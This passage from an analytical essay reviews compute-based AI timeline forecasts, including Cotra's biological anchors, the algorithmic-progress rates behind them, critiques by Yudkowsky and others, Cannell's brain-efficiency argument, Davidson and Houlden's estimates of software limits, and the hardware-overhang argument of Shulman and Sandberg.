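A medium-horizon network falls between the other two. The evolution anchor is the largest. It counts the computation of all animals throughout evolutionary history, as Ahuja and Schmidt explain in a 2023 review of criticisms of the anchor. Her lifetime figure is 10,000 times the simple product, 1e24, so even her lowest anchor allows for machines that learn much less efficiently than people.

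Cotra's forecast, the best-known one based on the brain, gave the most weight to the neural network anchors. She assumed that a transformative model would need about 1e16 FLOP/s to run at human speed. This was ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she judged that the network designs of 2020 were less sophisticated than the brain's. The discount argument would instead put the requirement below the brain estimate.

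To estimate the number of parameters from computing speed, Cotra noted that networks typically do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run. She expected 0.1 to 10 runs a second to be enough, since people speak about 2.5 words a second and the fastest human reactions take about a tenth of a second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settled on about 30, which implies 3e14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in the brain.

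She then calculated training compute as:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP needed for each second of the model's experience, and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of separate pieces of feedback the model needs to learn, with K and α taken from experiments on how data requirements grow with model size. H is the effective horizon, the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.

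Suppose a model with F = 1e16 needs 1e14 pieces of feedback. Training requires 1e30 FLOP if each piece takes one second, 4e33 if each takes an hour, and 3e37 if each takes a year. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought a model that handles customer service calls would spend most of its training learning to produce sensible English, with feedback after almost every word rather than at the end of each call. At the other extreme, she thought some human abilities might reflect selection over whole generations.

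According to *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander's account of the report, Cotra estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### How a yearly rate compounds

Cotra assumed that the compute requirement would halve every 3.5 years for the lifetime anchor and every 3 years for the short-horizon and genome anchors. She capped the total improvement at a factor of about 100 for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors and about 1,000 for the genome anchor. Across the whole model, her assumption was equivalent to an efficiency gain of roughly 30% a year.

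Over a decade, small differences in the rate become very large:

| Assumed rate | Fall in required compute over ten years |
|---|---|
| Halving every 3.5 years | 7-fold |
| Halving every 2.5 years | 16-fold |
| Halving every 16 months, as measured for AlexNet's accuracy | 180-fold |
| 2.1-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate for language models | 1,700-fold |
| 3-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate for language models | 59,000-fold |

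Using the last row instead of the second changes the answer by a factor of about 3,700. That is larger than the thousandfold gap between Moravec's figure for the brain and Bostrom's synapse count, which people had debated for decades. Forecasts using the much faster rates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* would give absurd results within ten years.

Cotra's forecast also caps the total reduction in compute requirements. If requirements fell three-fold a year, they would reach a 100-fold cap in just over four years and then stop falling. A forecaster who corrects Cotra's rate but keeps her caps would therefore miss most of the effect.

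### Yudkowsky's critique and Karnofsky's reply

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky published a long attack on the report. He mainly argued that the computation a brain or an evolving population performs is a very poor guide to what a different kind of machine will need, and that averaging six such numbers doesn't help if none of them is relevant.

He also rejected the idea of smooth progress. He expected researchers to find new basic approaches to AI that would make the existing calculations irrelevant. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares this to aeroplanes, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could build by 1920. A steady yearly improvement in engines would have described that change poorly.

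As Alexander's earlier post presents it, the most damaging part of the critique is that the report's forecast errs toward being too late. If today's methods would take until the 2050s to succeed, thousands of researchers have decades to discover something better, and any such discovery would bring the date forward. Uncertainty about new methods should therefore widen the forecast's range of dates and also shift it earlier.

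In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method. He still valued it because he used it to set bounds on AI timelines. He also replied to Yudkowsky that the argument does not depend on deep learning being the approach that eventually works.

This is a good argument for treating the report's large anchors as upper bounds. If an amount of compute would be enough with known methods, a new method can only lower the requirement. But an upper bound gives no reason to expect AI as late as the 2050s, and many readers took the median as a prediction.

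### Which assumption failed?

By 2022 Cotra had moved her estimate to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended her model to let AI systems speed up AI research, which moved its median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox checked the inputs of Davidson's model against newer data from Epoch AI. By 2026 Alexander no longer considered the 2050s plausible as a central estimate.

Alexander uses that comparison to find the mistake. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. By Epoch AI's figures, it grew 10.7-fold a year, with physical compute growing 3.6-fold and algorithms adding a 3-fold gain. Cotra and Davidson had assumed only a 1.3-fold gain from algorithms, so they must have expected physical compute to grow about 2.8-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, underestimating algorithmic gains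 accounts for about three quarters of the error.

Cotra wrote that she had spent "the least time thinking about algorithmic progress", and she relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study. She assumed a slower rate of improvement than the study had found, because she thought progress might be faster on narrow problems with clear benchmarks than on a general ability that nobody could measure directly.

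Alexander attributes the error in the algorithm rate to the study's easy target, but Hernandez and Brown found almost the same rate at a harder one. About a third of the error, again in orders of magnitude, came from Cotra's own adjustment. The rest is the difference between the rate for image classifiers and the estimated rate of 3-fold a year for language models. That estimate is too uncertain to treat as established fact, as Whitfill's criticism shows. Much of the measured gain also probably appears only in very large training runs, though a forecast of frontier systems can properly include such gains.

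Alexander also thinks that Cotra's anchors were about right and that correcting the growth rates alone would have made the forecast accurate. He cites Crox's recalculation, which put the arrival of AI able to automate the whole economy at about 2030. But faster growth alone moved Crox's date only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from cutting the training requirement from 1e36 to about 1e32 effective FLOP, which Crox did because he judged that AI systems could already do between 1% and 10% of the tasks in AI research. So his result is also evidence that the brain-based requirement was too high, although his figure for current automation was little more than an informed guess.

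Grok 4 can be used to check the lowest anchor, Cotra's lifetime anchor. If the compute requirement fell 3-fold a year, the anchor's median of 1e28 FLOP would have dropped to 4e25 by 2025, or to 1e26 with her cap. Grok 4 used 5e26 and did not transform the world. Either transformative AI needs more compute than the lifetime anchor allows, or the gains measured on language models don't carry over fully to the abilities it requires. At Cotra's slower rate, the requirement would still have been about 4e27, so Grok 4 is consistent with her version of the anchor.

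Alexander's argument about horizons is less convincing. He says the "seconds" version of the anchor can't be right, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds but aren't yet transformative. But Cotra's horizon is how long a model has to wait for useful feedback during training, not the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. Language models get feedback on every token and can still complete tasks that take people hours, which if anything supports a short horizon.

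Other readers had noticed the weak input earlier. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the forecast depended on a few assumptions, chiefly that Moore's law would continue, and that the figure for algorithmic progress came from one paper on image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra should have used ranges instead of single values for algorithmic progress and chip prices. With ranges, her model would have given much more probability to early dates.

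People still disagree about whether Yudkowsky was right. Alexander credits him with predicting earlier dates but points out that, as of February 2026, no new paradigm had replaced deep learning. Critics answered that reasoning models were the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, since they improved results without much more training compute. Alexander thinks that change is too small to count. One reader doubted that a better figure for algorithms would have changed the conclusion, suspecting that social pressure would have led to adjustments to other inputs until the date sounded reasonable. The report contains no evidence of this, but any model with so many free inputs is open to the same suspicion.

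### Is the brain already close to the limit?

The forecasts also depend on how far the compute requirement can fall. Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is close to the physical limits on energy use and that it also learns very efficiently.

Cannell's argument concerns the energy needed to move data. Sending a bit along a wire takes energy in proportion to the distance, and on a small enough device this exceeds the energy used for arithmetic. The brain stores each connection strength in the synapse that uses it, so it only has to send the output of each neuron. An ordinary chip has to fetch every connection strength from memory. Since a neuron may have 10,000 synapses, Cannell estimates that the brain has a roughly 10,000-fold advantage, which chips partly offset by reusing the numbers they fetch.

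If Cannell is right, hardware that matches the brain's efficiency will have little room for further improvement, and progress beyond human level should be slower. He does not conclude that human-level AI is far away, because he thinks what researchers lack is knowledge of the algorithm. In his view, people who knew what remains unknown about the brain could already train a brain-sized network on about 1,000 graphics chips. If the network's 1,000 copies could share everything they learned, they would together gather 1e9 seconds of experience in about 12 days. Cannell himself allows about a month.

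Several commenters objected that a limit on energy per operation doesn't set a minimum number of operations for a task. One gave the example of calculating the sine of an angle. A chip that has to answer in two steps needs a huge table of stored answers. With ten steps, it can first reduce the angle to a smaller range and use a smaller table, and with 200 it needs no table. Because neurons are slow, the brain has to finish most tasks in a few steps, so it may use large amounts of parallel machinery where a faster device could use a short program.

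Another commenter argued that a bird flies a long way on little energy, but that aeroplane fuel is cheap and passengers care more about speed. Energy may also matter little for a brain-sized network. Cannell estimates that each copy would draw about 1 kilowatt, far more than the brain's 20 watts, but at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour that costs about $880 a year, a small fraction of a salary.

The critics are right about the logic. Cannell replied that brains and trained networks are about equally efficient at some of the same tasks, which he takes as strong evidence that no algorithm is much better. This is some evidence, but brains and trained networks resemble each other, so they could share the same inefficiencies. The chess programs show that a serial search can replace much neural computation on one task, but nobody has shown whether the same is possible for learning.

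Byrnes is much more optimistic. In 2025 he argued that an AI that learned the way the brain does could run on little hardware. At his earlier estimate of 1e14 FLOP/s, a 32-year education would take 1e23 FLOP, which is 5,000 times less compute than Grok 4's training used. One RTX 4090 at its rated speed would need 38 years, but 1,000 of them would need two weeks if they could split the learning.

The brain proves that learning from as little data as a person gets is possible, and the large data requirements of language models are weak evidence about how much data a different method would need. But nobody has found an algorithm that learns from so little. If researchers do find one, forecasts based on the rising budgets for language models will have tracked the wrong quantity.

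### Six to sixteen orders of magnitude

In the Forethought analysis, Davidson and Tom Houlden try to estimate how much more efficient AI training could become. They assume that a future AI able to automate all AI research took 1e28 FLOP to train and matches a human expert when using the same run-time compute. Human learning takes 1e24 FLOP, so the AI's training is 4 orders of magnitude less efficient than a person's. They widen this to between 2 and 6 orders of magnitude because both figures are uncertain.

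Next they ask how much better than a person a learner could be, and list the possible gains:

| Source of improvement over human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| More data for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the traits of the most able people | 3 to 10 times |
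| Better learning rules than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low ends gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 seemed extremely high and suspected that some of the gains overlapped, so they reduced the high end to 10. Adding the gap between the AI and a person gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

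The largest potential saving in compute comes from Chinchilla scaling, under which compute-optimal training uses about 20 tokens of data per parameter. The brain has around 1e14 synapses, but if it takes in one piece of data a second, it receives only 1e9 pieces in 30 years. By the standards of a language model, that is far too little data for its size. A smaller network with more data could in theory reach the same loss with about 30,000 times less compute.

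Taken literally, that would put the equivalent of an adult's education at about 3e19 FLOP. At 20 pieces of data per parameter, this corresponds to a network of some 500 million parameters, a third the size of GPT-2, trained on 10 billion pieces of data. Nobody believes such a network could match an adult. The formula describes how well language models of a certain design predict text, and there is no good reason to expect it to hold for a brain.

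Davidson and Houlden avoid this conclusion by treating their limits as gains in capability from a fixed amount of training compute. They don't claim that the compute needed for a fixed capability could fall by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. This makes their estimate more believable, but we can't subtract it from a hardware requirement, because an AI becoming far more capable in a large data centre isn't evidence that a human-level AI would fit on a laptop.

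They acknowledge "a fair amount of guesswork" and say that the distance to the limits remains massively uncertain. They also note that the gains would be much larger than any seen so far, since the largest improvement in training efficiency that Epoch AI reports is about 2 orders of magnitude over three years, for GPT-2. Several rows in the table are close to pure judgement. No experiment has shown whether better learning rules would give a 3-fold gain or a 30-fold one.

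The limits affect how long AI could keep speeding up its own development. The key quantity in their model is r, the number of times software doubles in quality for each doubling of total research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. They start with 1.4, from image recognition, and raise it to 4 because better training also makes models more capable and post-training adds gains. They then lower it to 3 because they assume that computing power stops growing.

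Davidson and Houlden next adjust for gains that appear only at larger scales. They multiply by 9/16, the ratio of Epoch AI's halving time for image recognition to Hernandez and Brown's, to exclude methods that researchers could discover only because their computing power kept growing. This lowers r to 1.7, and a final deduction for approaching the limits brings it to 1.2.

In the model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. Starting from 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to those limits. If software can improve by 11 orders of magnitude, the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range, progress would speed up for about the first 2 and then slow down. They give a 60% chance that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten years.

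### When the software arrives after the hardware

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg asked in a 2010 talk whether the transition beyond human-level AI would be gradual or abrupt. They argued that this depends on whether hardware or software arrives last. Sandberg summarised the talk in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

If the software is ready first, researchers will build human-level AI as soon as they can afford a machine that barely runs it. They will have little computing power left for extra copies, so AI will initially grow no faster than hardware does. If the key ideas instead arrive 20 years after such a machine became affordable, and price-performance doubles every two years, the same budget will buy about 1,000 times as much computing power as one AI needs. Its owners could immediately run 1,000 copies, or fewer copies that are larger or faster. Sandberg calls this surplus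 a hardware overhang.

They conclude that people who doubt cheap hardware will soon lead to AI, because they think software is the obstacle, should expect AI later but also a more sudden change when it comes, with less time to prepare. Sandberg adds that it is hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and smooth.

Shulman and Sandberg thought in 2010 that software was probably the obstacle. Computers had become a billion times more powerful since 1970 without a similar improvement in AI, and new ideas seemed to arrive no faster than before. Language models have weakened that evidence, because developers have since used nearly all the compute they could buy and built better systems with it.

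But their argument covers only the compute needed to run an AI, and modern systems take far more to train. Suppose a company trains a human-level system with 1e28 FLOP over 100 days. Its chips must deliver about 1.2e21 FLOP/s, which is enough to run over a million copies at 1e15 FLOP/s each, if the chips have enough memory. So even if the company can barely afford the training run, it will have a large surplus of hardware when training ends. If Byrnes is right about brain-like learning, the surplus would be even larger, and anyone with a few thousand gaming cards would also have a surplus.
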